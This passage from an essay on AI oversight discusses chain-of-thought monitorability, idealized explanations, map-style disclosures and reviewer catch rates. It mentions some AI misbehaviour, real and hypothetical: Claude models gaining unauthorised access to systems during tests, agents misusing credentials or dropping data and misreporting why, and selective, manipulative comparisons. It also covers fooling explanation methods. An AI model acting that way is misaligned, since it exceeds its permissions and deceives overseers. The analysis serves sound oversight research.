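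While developing its R1 reasoning model, released in 2025, DeepSeek found that an earlier version mixed languages in its traces, so it added a reward for using the intended language. It reported that this made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. The reward did not fully solve the problem. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1 and some other models often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their traces, then returned to coherent prose in their final answers. Claude models wrote more legible traces.

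OpenAI's o3 model also wrote some strange traces. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant compares them to personal notes in a shorthand that evolved over time and that nobody else could read. On this view, the odd words may still be useful, but readers don't know what they mean. The participant would like to see experiments that train a model to translate such text into ordinary language.

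Penalising the content of a reasoning trace can make it less informative. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the traces of several models during training. It found no clear harm but still aims not to grade traces, because it expects that enough of this pressure would make them less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic, including a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward calculation and affected three models. Laboratories therefore can't always be sure which training pressures have shaped a trace, even when their policy is not to grade traces.

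Readable traces are of limited use if models stop writing down their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By September, safety researchers were saying that its new Astra model reasoned less in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing a trace, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what their traces contain. OpenAI expects both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor.

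### Training the trace or translating it

Kirchner and colleagues used the same text both to find an answer and to show a reader that it was right. They suspected that this had made the legibility tax look larger than necessary, and proposed leaving the model's reasoning unchanged and having a second model turn it into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. REMUL and the method from Anwar and colleagues instead apply training to the reasoning trace itself.

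Translating a model's reasoning trace into more readable language leaves the original intact, so an investigator can still go back to it. Training the model to write more readable traces changes the traces themselves. If that training teaches the model to reason in a tidy but misleading way, there may be no unaltered version left to compare.

A translator may write a good argument of its own instead of conveying the original reasoning. Kim and Lee's reward would not prevent this, because it only requires the same answer. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel method for adding 36 and 59 went through such a translator, a textbook account of carrying the 1 would satisfy the reward. A translation could also say that the agent dropped the incomplete records because they were unreliable, when it actually dropped them for convenience. Such inventions would mislead an investigator, though they would not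 matter to someone who only wants to check the results.

A developer could make the translator's reward stricter by using the planted-hint test for summaries and penalising any translation that omits a hint mentioned in the trace. The prediction test from Mayne and colleagues could also serve as a reward. The REMUL experiment with hints suggests using several such tests and keeping some out of training. Even if the translator learned to game them, the model's own reasoning would be unaffected.

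Translation can't fully replace readable traces. If a trace drifts into private shorthand, perhaps only the translator will be able to read it, and nobody could tell whether the translation was accurate. If the model doesn't write down most of its reasoning, there will be little to translate. A specialist with a few hours must be able to read the trace well enough to check a sample of the translations, even if a reviewer with ten minutes can't.

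## When should an explanation be simplified?

Even an honest translator of a reasoning trace has to omit some parts and approximate others. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether an explanation can still be good if its details are false.

### The dispute over false explanations

Black-box models are too complex for anyone to follow, and in 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explanations of them "must be wrong". A simple explanation that matched such a model on every input could replace the model. Any other simple explanation is sometimes wrong, and the reader can't tell when. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, Rudin concluded that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions.

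Others object that methods such as LIME and SHAP generate reasons after the model has produced its answer, and that these may not be the reasons that led to it. Babic and Cohen (2023) call such algorithms "insincere-by-design".

Rudin shows that a simple explanation must differ from the model somewhere, but an overseer mostly wants to know whether it differs on the case in front of them. Replacing the model with a readable one isn't always possible either. A bank might do nearly as well with a short list of lending rules as with a neural network, but nobody has a readable substitute for an agent built on a language model.

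The philosopher Will Fleisher defended methods such as LIME in 2022 by comparing them with scientific models. To explain why a model refused a loan, LIME makes many changes to the application, records the model's answer to each version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers. The model doesn't compute that sum, but physicists also learn about real slopes by studying frictionless planes, which don't exist. In Knoks and Raleigh's summary of the argument (*XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, 2022), LIME can represent causal patterns in a network even though it predicts the network's answers imperfectly, so imperfection is no reason in principle to reject it. *Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that whether a particular distortion is appropriate depends on the model and the audience.

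In Knoks and Raleigh's survey, the optimist Páez points out that an engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though that physics is strictly speaking false. Durán, who is more sceptical, compares typical AI explanations to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which accounted for their apparent backward motion but put the Earth at the centre and gave no real understanding of why the motion occurs. Both theories are false, so we need some other way to tell a useful distortion from a misleading one.

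### Distorting only what makes no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed a criterion. In minimalist idealization, as philosophers call it, a scientist keeps the difference-makers, meaning the factors whose removal or change would alter the outcome, and distorts only the rest. Sullivan's main example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law assumes that gas particles don't interact, although they do. A more accurate equation adds corrections for the interactions:

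PV / nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

In this version, v is the volume of one mole of the gas, and B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −120 cubic centimetres per mole. At atmospheric pressure, a mole fills about 24,500 cubic centimetres, so the first correction is about −0.5%. If we squeeze the gas into a twentieth of that space, the correction grows to about −10%, and the same false assumption is no longer harmless.

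Sullivan argues that the simple law would be worth having even if everyone could use the longer equation. The simple law leaves out the interactions and still gives the right answer, which shows that the interactions don't matter under ordinary conditions. Someone reading the longer equation would have to work that out from the size of each term.

### The 5-kilometre limit

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which harms protected nature reserves. The model followed nitrogen from roads for only 5 kilometres but followed nitrogen from farms much farther. Sullivan says the 5-kilometre limit was meant to reduce computation but shifted too much of the blame from motorways to farms.

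RIVM, the national institute that runs the model, describes a narrower problem. Roest, van der Maas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen* that the limit applied only to calculations for permits, such as a permit to build a road. The limit was a policy choice, and the model could have calculated deposition at greater distances. RIVM's national monitoring had no such limit, so the national totals for roads and farms weren't distorted, but the permits were unequal. If a new road and a new barn were each 6 kilometres from a nature reserve, the calculations would count only the nitrogen from the barn.

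Roest and colleagues give figures for a source near the ground that releases about 850 kilograms of nitrogen oxides a year:

| Distance from the source | Nitrogen landing there each year (moles per hectare) | Share of the source's nitrogen that has landed by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 53 | 0.2% |
| 500 metres | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| 5 kilometres | 0.03 | 6% |
| 20 kilometres | Less than 0.01 | 11% |

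Whether the limit left out anything important depends on the question. A hectare 5 kilometres from the road receives over 1,700 times less nitrogen than one at 50 metres, so someone comparing individual fields could ignore nitrogen that far away, but someone adding up all the nitrogen from the road would miss 94% of the total. Even at 5 kilometres, the amount was six times the 0.005 moles per hectare at which the calculations stopped for other sources.

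In January 2021, the highest Dutch administrative court told the government to justify the limit better. Roest and colleagues found no scientific grounds for choosing any single distance. The government then set a limit of 25 kilometres for all sources, and the court accepted it in April 2023, according to a minister's letter published by the Tweede Kamer in *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2023). The main argument for this limit was that the model can't reliably attribute nitrogen to a single source beyond that distance.

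Most of the nitrogen still lands more than 25 kilometres away. The court treated it as part of the national total, which the government has to deal with by other means. An official deciding on one permit can therefore leave it out, and it will still be counted. Similarly, an explanation of an AI system could leave out some details of a run if someone other than the reviewer is responsible for those details and has the records to examine them.

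### Sullivan's three tests

Sullivan's framework for examining an explanation has four stages. Researchers first settle what the explanation is for, then what kind of idealization it uses and why that kind suits the purpose. Next they choose a test of whether the method meets the standards for that kind of idealization. Finally, they check whether the explanation's recipients understand its purpose and limits. The gas law does well at this last stage because physicists know where its distortions lie, whereas a loan applicant given a list of important features probably doesn't know where the list is distorted.

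Sullivan considers three tests for the testing stage, assuming that AI explanations aim at minimalist idealization. Let b be the black-box model and e the simplified model that explains it.

The matching test requires both models to give the same output for every possible input x:

b(x) = e(x)

The removal test looks at one decision. Let X be all the features of the input and I the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The black-box model must give the same decision after someone removes any group of features Y drawn from I:

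b(X − Y) = b(X)

The probabilistic test relaxes either of these. It requires the matching or removal condition to hold with a probability above some threshold t.

The matching test does not check which features an explanation names, so Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail explanations nearly passed it while citing the wrong reasons. The removal test does check this, and an explanation can fail it even if removing all the omitted features together leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose a model refuses any loan with a risk score above 10. One applicant's high debt adds 12, a recent move adds 4, and a long time in the same job subtracts 4, for a total of 12. An explanation mentions only the debt. If we remove both the move and the job, the score is still 12 and the model still refuses. But if we remove only the move, the score falls to 8 and the model approves the loan, so the explanation should have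 included the move.

The sufficiency test, which keeps only the named features, would have missed this because it removes the move and the job together. The removal test catches it by trying every combination of the supposedly irrelevant features, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 features give more than a million.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort more than they should. In a 2019 comparison she cites, the best explanation method agreed with the black-box model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse, so these methods fail the matching test. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the removal test directly, but other researchers had manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations to hide the feature that mattered most. The methods might pass the probabilistic test if the threshold were low enough. A low threshold could be acceptable for finding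 bugs, but a person affected by a decision usually wants the actual reason for it, which may not be the most probable one.

This evidence is uneven. LIME approximates a model only near one input, so we shouldn't expect it to match the model everywhere. The manipulation shows that the methods can fail the removal test when someone deliberately tries to make them fail, but not how often they fail otherwise. Still, nobody has shown that they pass, so an overseer would be unwise to assume that whatever LIME leaves out is irrelevant.

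Sullivan also examines counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman's loan application mainly because of her gender, but would have approved it if she had owed less. Advice to pay off some debt may help her get the loan, but it hides discrimination if it is given as the explanation for the refusal. Sullivan accepts leaving out the main reason as long as the bank makes clear that it is giving advice. The advice must then be right about the world as well as the model. For instance, if the applicant changes jobs to earn more, she will have spent less time in her current job, which may make the model less likely to approve her.

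### A rule for overseers

A rejected applicant and an auditor looking for discrimination need different explanations of the same rejection because they have different decisions to make. This suggests that an explanation for an overseer may leave something out or distort it if stating it accurately would not change the overseer's decision.

Strevens and Sullivan ask what makes a difference to the outcome being explained, whereas the rule concerns what makes a difference to the overseer. A detail can matter for one and not the other. Suppose the data-analysis agent got its data by using another employee's password. The results would be the same if it had used its own access, but the reviewer would want to know about the password. Conversely, a different rounding method might change the third decimal place of every result without affecting whether the reviewer should approve the analysis.

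The rule is meant for a reader who understands the restored detail. A harmless error message that looks alarming might lead a nervous reviewer to reject a sound analysis, but that is not a reason to include the message in the explanation.

Like the removal test, the rule has to cover combinations. Suppose the agent dropped records with missing values, which removed 3% of patients, and separately excluded one hospital because its files were in an old format. Either step might be acceptable alone, so a writer who checks each one separately would leave both out of the explanation. But if most of the remaining patients over 80 were at that hospital, the two steps together could make the results useless for older people.

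### Choosing how much to include

Overseers often don't have time to read every detail that might matter. In a hypothetical case, an agent's run contains one serious fault, and a reviewer has ten minutes to find it. The chance of catching the fault is the chance that the account of the run includes it, times the chance that the reviewer then notices it.

| Account | Contains the fault | Reviewer notices it | Reviewer catches it |
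|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 40 items | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 400 items | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 items, chosen by danger | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The full record of 400 items is the most faithful account, but this reviewer would do worst with it, catching the fault less than a third of the time. Among the accounts whose items aren't specially selected, the reviewer would do best with the one that has 40 items. They would do better still with ten items chosen by how much harm each could do.

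That advantage depends on choosing well. A ten-item account needs at least a 72% chance of containing the fault to match the 40-item one, since 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.68. An average of 90% can also hide a weakness. Suppose that four faults in five are of a familiar kind, which the selection always includes, and that it includes only half of the unfamiliar ones. The average is then

0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90

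For an unfamiliar fault, however, the chance of catching it is 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.48. If the 40-item account is equally likely to contain either kind of fault, the chance of catching an unfamiliar one with it is much higher, at 0.68. A short list of known dangers therefore works well where most faults resemble earlier ones, but not for a new kind of agent or task.

A company that tests its reviewers with planted errors could also vary the length of the accounts, to replace the invented figures with its own measurements. It would need to record separately whether each account contained the error and whether the reviewer noticed it, because training reviewers wouldn't help if the account left the error out, and a longer account would probably make things worse if they overlooked an error that was included.

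### Three oversight tasks

In a routine review, the overseer decides whether to accept work or send it back. Time is short and most mistakes are easy to fix later, so a short account of the riskiest steps makes sense. For the data analysis, it would include the dropped records and any change to how the agent measured success, and leave out repeated file reads, retried downloads and formatting. If a team reviews 1,000 runs a week and 2% of them have a serious fault, then based on the figures above, the team would catch about 11 of the 20 faults with an ordinary ten-item account and about 17 if the ten items were chosen by how dangerous they are.

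Some routine work may need even less explanation. Knoks and Raleigh think that a good track record is sometimes enough reason to trust an opaque system. Their example is a network that reads standardised scans of one organ, where new inputs are unlikely to differ much from old ones. Similarly, an agent that has produced the same monthly report from the same database for two years may need to give only a line or two about its work. If someone connects a new source of data, the track record no longer gives the reviewer much reason to trust the report, and the agent should go back to giving the longer account.

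Routine reviews can also miss problems that are negligible in any one run but large in total. An agent might lose 1% of the records in each of 200 analyses, always from the same clinic. No reviewer would reject a single analysis over this, but the organisation would want to know that its research consistently underrepresented that clinic. Someone has to look at the runs together, using a different account from the one each reviewer reads.

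A reviewer who is asked to approve an irreversible action needs more detail about fewer things. Suppose an agent has copied a customer database to a new system and asks permission to delete the old one. The reviewer needs to know exactly what the agent will delete, whether the copy is complete and whether anyone still uses the original. The explanation can leave out most of how the agent wrote the copying program. Raw figures are often better here than a summary. "2,400,000 records in the old database and 2,399,100 in the new one" is not much longer than "The copy succeeded", and it lets the reviewer see that 900 records are missing.

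What is worth including also depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a detail has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a mistake. If the mistake would be a wrong deletion costing $1 million, the detail is worth $100 on average, which easily justifies a minute of the reviewer's time. In a routine review where a mistake costs $500 to correct, the same detail is worth 5 cents. An explanation of an irreversible action should therefore lean towards mentioning possible dangers.

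Adding every conceivable danger would bring back the problem of the 400-item account. But the agent can usually wait, so the reviewer doesn't have to finish in ten minutes. If an hour's reading raised the chance of noticing a fault that is among the 40 items from 0.80 to 0.95, the overall chance of catching a fault would rise from 0.68 to 0.81. It makes sense to check whether the reviewer really has a deadline before shortening an account of an irreversible action.

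The rule allows little cutting when an explanation is for an investigation after an incident, because any step might turn out to matter. The investigator needs the full record and time to read it. If a week's work raised the chance of noticing the fault among all 400 items from 0.30 to 0.90, the full record would do better than any of the shorter accounts. Summaries still help the investigator decide where to start.

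An investigator can also use several simplified accounts together. Sullivan calls this multiple-model idealization and suggests it as a remedy for the failures of LIME and SHAP. Chemists, for example, use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. AI explanation methods can also have different weaknesses. In one study, an attack designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

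Sullivan acknowledges that there is no agreed way to combine conflicting explanations, and that several at once may confuse ordinary users. She therefore thinks this approach may suit only engineers auditing a model. Conflicts are less of a problem for an investigator, who can treat them as leads. If an agent's report gives one reason for dropping the records and its reasoning trace gives another, the investigator has good reason to look more closely at that decision.

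Once the investigator has found the cause, they have to explain it to someone who will decide what to do. A manager choosing between withdrawing the agent and changing one of its instructions needs to know whether the fault could recur in other tasks. They probably don't need the explanations that the investigator ruled out.

### Knowing what matters in advance

The rule is hard to apply mainly because whoever simplifies the account must already know what would change the decision. Knoks and Raleigh raise a similar objection to the comparison between AI explanations and scientific models. They agree with the optimists that a simplified model can give some real understanding of a network. But a physicist who ignores interactions between gas particles knows what the model leaves out and can judge when it might matter. With a neural network, "we lack an independent grip on the target phenomenon".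 We don't know how the network turns its input into an output, so we can't tell what a simplified model omits or when the omissions might matter.

This objection is strong against simplified accounts of what happens inside a model, but weaker against accounts of an agent's actions, because a log records those. Someone still has to read the log and recognise what matters, and if people had time to do that for every run, they wouldn't need the account.

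Experiments can avoid part of the problem. A reviewer can find out whether dropping the incomplete records mattered without understanding why the agent did it. They can repeat the analysis with the records included, perhaps by estimating the missing values, and see whether the conclusion changes. This is a version of the removal test for a step in a task.

Several writers on AI explanations say that explanations should be tested before people rely on them. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanation methods can help scientists when properly embedded in research. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends approximate explanations as long as users acknowledge that they are approximate and test them against evidence.

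Some faults appear only when two steps combine, and a 300-step run has 44,850 pairs of steps, which is too many to test. Repeating a step also checks only the outcome, so it would not reveal that the agent had used someone else's password.

Another partial remedy is to compare a random sample of accounts with the full records. If a fraction f of all accounts omit something that would have changed the decision, the chance of finding at least one of these among n checked accounts is

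1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of accounts have a bad omission, checking 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 59 gives a 95% chance. This assumes that the checker spots every omission. A checker who rushes and spots only 30% of them needs about 198 checks to reach 95%, so one careful check is worth about three hurried ones. The sample has to be random, because checking only suspicious accounts would miss those that read smoothly but leave something out.

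Random checks show how often the accounts are wrong, and they can reveal a kind of danger the selection has been missing. They are much less useful for protecting a particular decision. If the reviewer picked 15 of the agent's 300 steps at random, they would have only a 5% chance of including the step that dropped the records. Someone therefore has to check the important facts of each irreversible action before approving it.

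Overseers can also ask for more detail. If each line of an account links to the matching part of the log, a reviewer who doubts the line about cleaning the data can follow the link and find the dropped records. A short account can then serve people with different needs without the writer having to guess all of them in advance.

This helps only when something in the account makes the reader suspicious. Take the ten items chosen by danger, which miss the fault 10% of the time. Suppose that in those cases the reviewer opens the full record one time in five and then has the usual 30% chance of noticing the fault. The gain is

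0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006

so the chance of catching the fault rises only from 0.855 to 0.861. The yacht's navigator in the Indian Ocean also had more detail available, and saw no reason to zoom in. Access to the record is most useful for faults that the account mentions vaguely, such as the dropped records behind "cleaned the data". For those it can make the difference between a line that the reviewer skims and one that they check. The extra detail should come straight from the log, not from an agent that might invent it.

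## How should the loss be disclosed?

A reviewer opens the full log only if something in the account gives them a reason to. The writer can provide that reason by disclosing what they left out or altered and how much it matters. Mapmakers have long printed such disclosures in the margins of maps, and several of these would work in explanations of AI systems with little change.

### What readers learn from a map's margin

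A map's scale is the most familiar of these statements, and it shows readers that small objects can't appear at their true size. An experienced reader knows from the projection's name which measurements to trust, but the name doesn't help readers who haven't learned what it implies.

A map's legend explains the symbols and also shows which distinctions the mapmaker left out. If it has one green for "forest", readers shouldn't expect to tell pines from oaks. A "not to scale" note warns against measuring anything on the map, but doesn't identify which distances are wrong or by how much.

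Some maps also state the smallest feature they show. CORINE, the European land-cover map, leaves out features smaller than 25 hectares. If it shows no lake in a place, there is probably no lake larger than that, though there may be a smaller one. An agent's account could include a similar threshold, such as "This account mentions every step that removed more than 1% of the records." The reviewer could then infer that any unmentioned step removed 1% or less. But ten unmentioned steps that each removed 0.9% would together remove more than 8%, so the account should also give the total removed.

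An explanation could mark whether each sentence comes from the log, the reasoning trace or what the agent wrote afterwards. Many older nautical charts do something similar with a source diagram, a small inset map that divides the chart by survey and gives details such as each survey's date. A sailor might see that the depths in one bay come from a modern sonar survey and those in the next from a weighted line lowered in 1870.

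### The accuracy rule of 1947

For half a century, US government mapmakers followed a rule for declaring how accurate a map was. USGS's *Map Accuracy Standards*, a fact sheet from the US Geological Survey, reprints the 1947 version. On maps at 1:20,000 or a smaller scale, no more than 10% of the tested points may be off by more than a fiftieth of an inch, measured on the map. At 1:24,000, that comes to

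1/50 inch × 24,000 = 480 inches = 40 feet

on the ground, or about 12 metres. The testers choose at least 20 points, such as road junctions, find their true positions with a more accurate survey and compare the two. If the map passes, its legend includes the sentence "This map complies with National Map Accuracy Standards."

With 20 test points, two can be more than 40 feet off, and the rule doesn't limit how far off those two may be. A map can also pass by luck. Suppose that 20% of all the points on a map are too far off, twice the permitted share. If the testers pick 20 points at random, the chance that no more than two of them are bad is

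0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ + 190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.21

so about one such map in five would pass.

The sentence in the legend also covers less than a casual reader might assume. Testers use only points they can locate precisely on the ground, which excludes the edge of a wood or a boundary between soils. The numerical limits don't apply to names, road classes, or features the mapmaker omitted or displaced for legibility. USGS puts "errors" in quotation marks when it discusses these changes, and treats them as necessary results of drawing complex features at a reduced scale.

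A test of an agent's accounts could have the same gaps. Someone checking 20 claims against the log would naturally choose claims with clear answers, such as file names and counts. A good score would reveal little about the agent's reasons and nothing about the steps it didn't mention.

Under another part of the 1947 rule, a map that is a considerable enlargement of an earlier one must be labeled as such in its legend. Enlarging a map makes it look more detailed without adding any information. The same thing can happen when a reviewer asks for a longer summary. If the agent expands the existing summary without going back to the log, the longer version should be labeled as an enlargement.

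Under the rule, a map that failed the test omitted any mention of the standard, so a reader who found no statement couldn't tell whether the map had failed or the agency had never tried to make it comply. A later standard from the FGDC, the US government's committee for geographic data, replaced this rule and has mapmakers report how accurate the map is. A hiker and an engineer laying a pipeline can then each decide whether an accuracy of 15 metres is good enough.

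### Searched and unsearched water

Nautical charts deal better with what nobody has checked. Many divide the sea into zones of confidence, which describe both how accurate the depths are and how thoroughly surveyors searched the seafloor. According to Kartverket's *Zones of Confidence (ZOC) Table*, from Norway's mapping authority, the expected depth error in the best zone is within

0.5 metres + 1% of the depth

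For water with a charted depth of 10 metres, the zones compare as follows.

| Zone | Expected depth error | What a sailor can assume about the seafloor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Within 0.6 m | Surveyors searched the whole area and measured the significant features |
| A2 | Within 1.2 m | The same |
| B | Within 1.2 m | Uncharted dangers are unlikely but possible |
| C | Within 2.5 m | Some depths may differ from the chart |
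| D | Worse than C | Some depths may differ greatly from the chart |
| U | Unknown | Nobody has assessed the data |

A ship that needs 8 metres of water has enough margin for the depth error in zone B but not in zone C. The difference between zones A2 and B is more useful for AI explanations. Measured depths are equally accurate in both, but surveyors searched all of A2, so an empty patch of chart there is evidence that nothing dangerous is present. They did not search all of B, so a rock could lie between two accurate measurements.

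Zone U marks areas where nobody has assessed the data, which may be good or bad. Hydrographers advise sailors to be as careful there as in zone D. If the 1947 rule had included a similar category, readers could have distinguished maps that failed from maps that nobody tested.

On electronic charts, the zones appear as groups of stars, from six for A1 to two for D. No zone has a single star because sailors could mistake it for the symbol for a rock, according to the UK's chart service (Admiralty, 2023). Designers of AI explanations need to avoid similar confusion. For example, the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist looked like confirmation but only showed what the agent itself had claimed.

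Zones of confidence would not have saved Vestas Wind, because they rate the survey and not what a chart company later does with it. An overseer similarly needs separate statements about the record, including whether the log is complete and who wrote it, and about what the writer of the account did to that record.

### Showing more than one version

In 1991, Monmonier proposed that mapmakers replace the single map with a sequence that included both plausible and extreme versions, and that they let readers explore the data themselves. He also wanted scholars to disclose the trial designs they had rejected, including those that didn't support their argument. All maps distort, but two maps can distort in different ways, so a reader who sees both may get closer to the truth. Roth and colleagues credit web maps with freeing the public from the single map, since users can move between scales and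 sometimes change the style.

The lender who had two equally accurate lists of reasons for refusing a loan could follow this advice by showing both, with the rule behind each. The applicant would see credit use on one list and might notice that the lender's figure for it was wrong. An agent that dropped incomplete records could report its main result twice, once without those records and once with the missing values estimated. If the figures were 12.1% and 12.4%, even a reviewer who knew no statistics would see that the choice made little difference to that result.

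Monmonier recognised that someone could also use a sequence of maps to manipulate people, much as Masters and colleagues' route-finding agent did with its selective comparisons. It is therefore safer to decide which alternatives to report before anyone knows how they turn out.

### Do people understand the notices?

Hurricane forecasts show how easily people misread even a prominent notice. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone around the storm's expected path. The cone shows where the centre of the storm might go, but not how large the storm is or how far from the centre there may be damage. The agency has traditionally set the cone's width so that about two thirds of its forecast errors from recent years would fall inside, which means roughly one storm in three will stray outside it.

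Broad and colleagues (2007) studied how people in Florida misinterpreted the cone during the 2004 season. That August, forecasters expected Hurricane Charley to strike near Tampa, but it turned and came ashore further south, around Punta Gorda. Punta Gorda was inside the cone, but many people had paid more attention to the line down the middle. The map showed its uncertainty accurately, but the line was easier to read.

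Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people could also mistake the widening cone for a growing storm. The researchers compared the cone with a display of many possible tracks, which is close to Monmonier's idea of showing several maps. That display gave people a better sense of where the storm was likely to go. But people judging the danger to one place could give too much weight to a single track that crossed it. A reviewer who sees five versions of a result might similarly fix on the one that matches what they expected.

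Prestby describes a 2018 study by Kong, Liu and Karahalios in which people relied heavily on a chart's slanted title to work out its message. A caveat at the bottom of a report is therefore unlikely to correct a headline such as "Treatment improves survival". It would be better to change the headline to "Treatment improves survival among patients with complete records".

Some evidence suggests that caveats on AI output help people use it better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

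Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment on flat prices supports the same conclusion. Telling people that a flat was unusual probably helped because the message was about the flat they were assessing. A notice that the model was sometimes inaccurate would have applied equally to every flat.

In both experiments, people were warned that an answer might be wrong. A warning that an explanation is incomplete is harder to act on, because the reader has to imagine what might be missing. "Some steps omitted" is therefore almost useless, while a specific note such as "Omits 64 repeated downloads" lets the reviewer decide whether the omission matters.

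### A notice for each operator

Mapmakers don't usually mark each house they have moved or bend they have widened. They give notices about the map as a whole, and readers learn the rest from experience with other maps. Readers of AI explanations have less experience, so they need more specific notices, and the right notice depends on the operator.

| Operator | In an explanation | What may be lost | Notice needed |
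|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Leaving out routine steps | A step that looked routine but changed the result | How many steps are missing, and the rule for choosing them |
| Reclassify | Calling timeouts and refused logins "errors" | Differences within a class | What each class contains, with counts |
| Aggregate | Turning forty edits into "cleaned the data" | The one edit that mattered | The number of edits, and the one with the largest effect |
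| Collapse | Reducing an hour of debugging to "fixed a bug" | How much was involved | The time taken or the number of attempts |
| Merge | Putting similar features of a model in one box | Members that don't fit the label | A way to expand the group |
| Displace | Describing related steps together | The order of events, and so what could have caused what | "Not in order of time", with step numbers |
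| Exaggerate | Giving one step a whole paragraph | A sense of proportion | That emphasis doesn't match effect, plus the measured effect if anyone knows it |
| Simplify | Giving only the turning points of a long search | The options the agent gave up, and why | How many options are missing, and what counted as a turning point |
| Smooth | Removing contradictions from a reasoning trace | Signs that the model was undecided | That the original contains contradictions, with a link to them |
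| Typify | Making up a "typical" query | Rare cases, and the fact that the query never ran | "Invented example", next to a real one |

Several of these notices are numbers that software can take directly from the log, such as the count of missing steps, so they take no effort from the writer and are hard to slant. The notice for exaggeration is more difficult, because someone has to measure a step's effect before stating it. If nobody has measured the effect, the writer can at least say so.

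A notice that steps were omitted needs to state the rule for choosing them as well as the count. An account may be excellent even if "Omits 288 of 300 steps" sounds alarming. "Omits steps that changed no data" is more informative, and the reviewer can test it by looking at a few of the omitted steps.

The table has no row for fabrication because no notice makes it acceptable. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, a footnote reading "this explanation may not reflect the actual computation" would have been true, but the reader still wouldn't have known how the model added the numbers. A company could fairly present such text as an explanation of how to do the sum, but should not present it as an explanation of what the model did.

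### A specimen disclosure

For the agent that analysed a data set in 300 steps, a disclosure might read as follows.

> This account covers 12 of the agent's 300 steps, grouped by topic rather than in chronological order. It omits 171 file reads, 64 repeated downloads and 53 formatting steps. At step 140, the agent dropped 1,240 of 41,300 records (3%) because a value was missing. Estimating those values instead changes the main result from 12.1% to 12.4%. Software compared the data before and after every step and found no other change in the number of records. It also compared the original files with a backup and found no changes. Nobody has checked whether the patients in the dropped records differ from the rest, whether the agent used only its own login, or whether its stated reason for dropping the records was the real one. Software took the counts from the log, and the agent wrote the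 descriptions. The full log is available until 31 March.

The disclosure takes about half a minute to read, which is short enough for a reviewer with ten minutes. The account itself should also mention the dropped records, because the reviewer shouldn't first learn the most important fact from the disclosure.

The lists under "checked and absent" and "not checked" serve the same purpose as zones A2 and B. Without them, a reviewer who saw no mention of a borrowed password might assume that someone had looked for one. The lists show that nobody has, so the reviewer can ask for a search of the log before approving the analysis. The last item under "not checked" will often stay there, because there may be no reliable way to check it.

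Each entry under "checked and absent" also includes the method, because the value of finding nothing depends on how the search was done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why the method matters. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts.

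That search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

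In July, a reader who knew only that Anthropic had found three incidents might have taken three as the total. Knowing how Anthropic had searched could have led the reader to ask what the agent might have missed. The later search is far broader, but Claude reviewed only about 2% of the transcripts and would have missed any incident that left none of the signs used in the first scan. Anthropic gives enough detail for a reader to work this out, and states that the assessment excludes a separate incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

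### Disclosure in practice

Error nodes in attribution graphs are one of the best existing ways to disclose the loss. A reader following a path sees each gap where it occurs, without having to remember a warning from the introduction. The number of error nodes also varies between graphs, so readers can see which graphs have more gaps. But anyone who turns the graph into a simpler diagram or a paragraph has to keep these marks, and it is tempting to omit them because they explain nothing.

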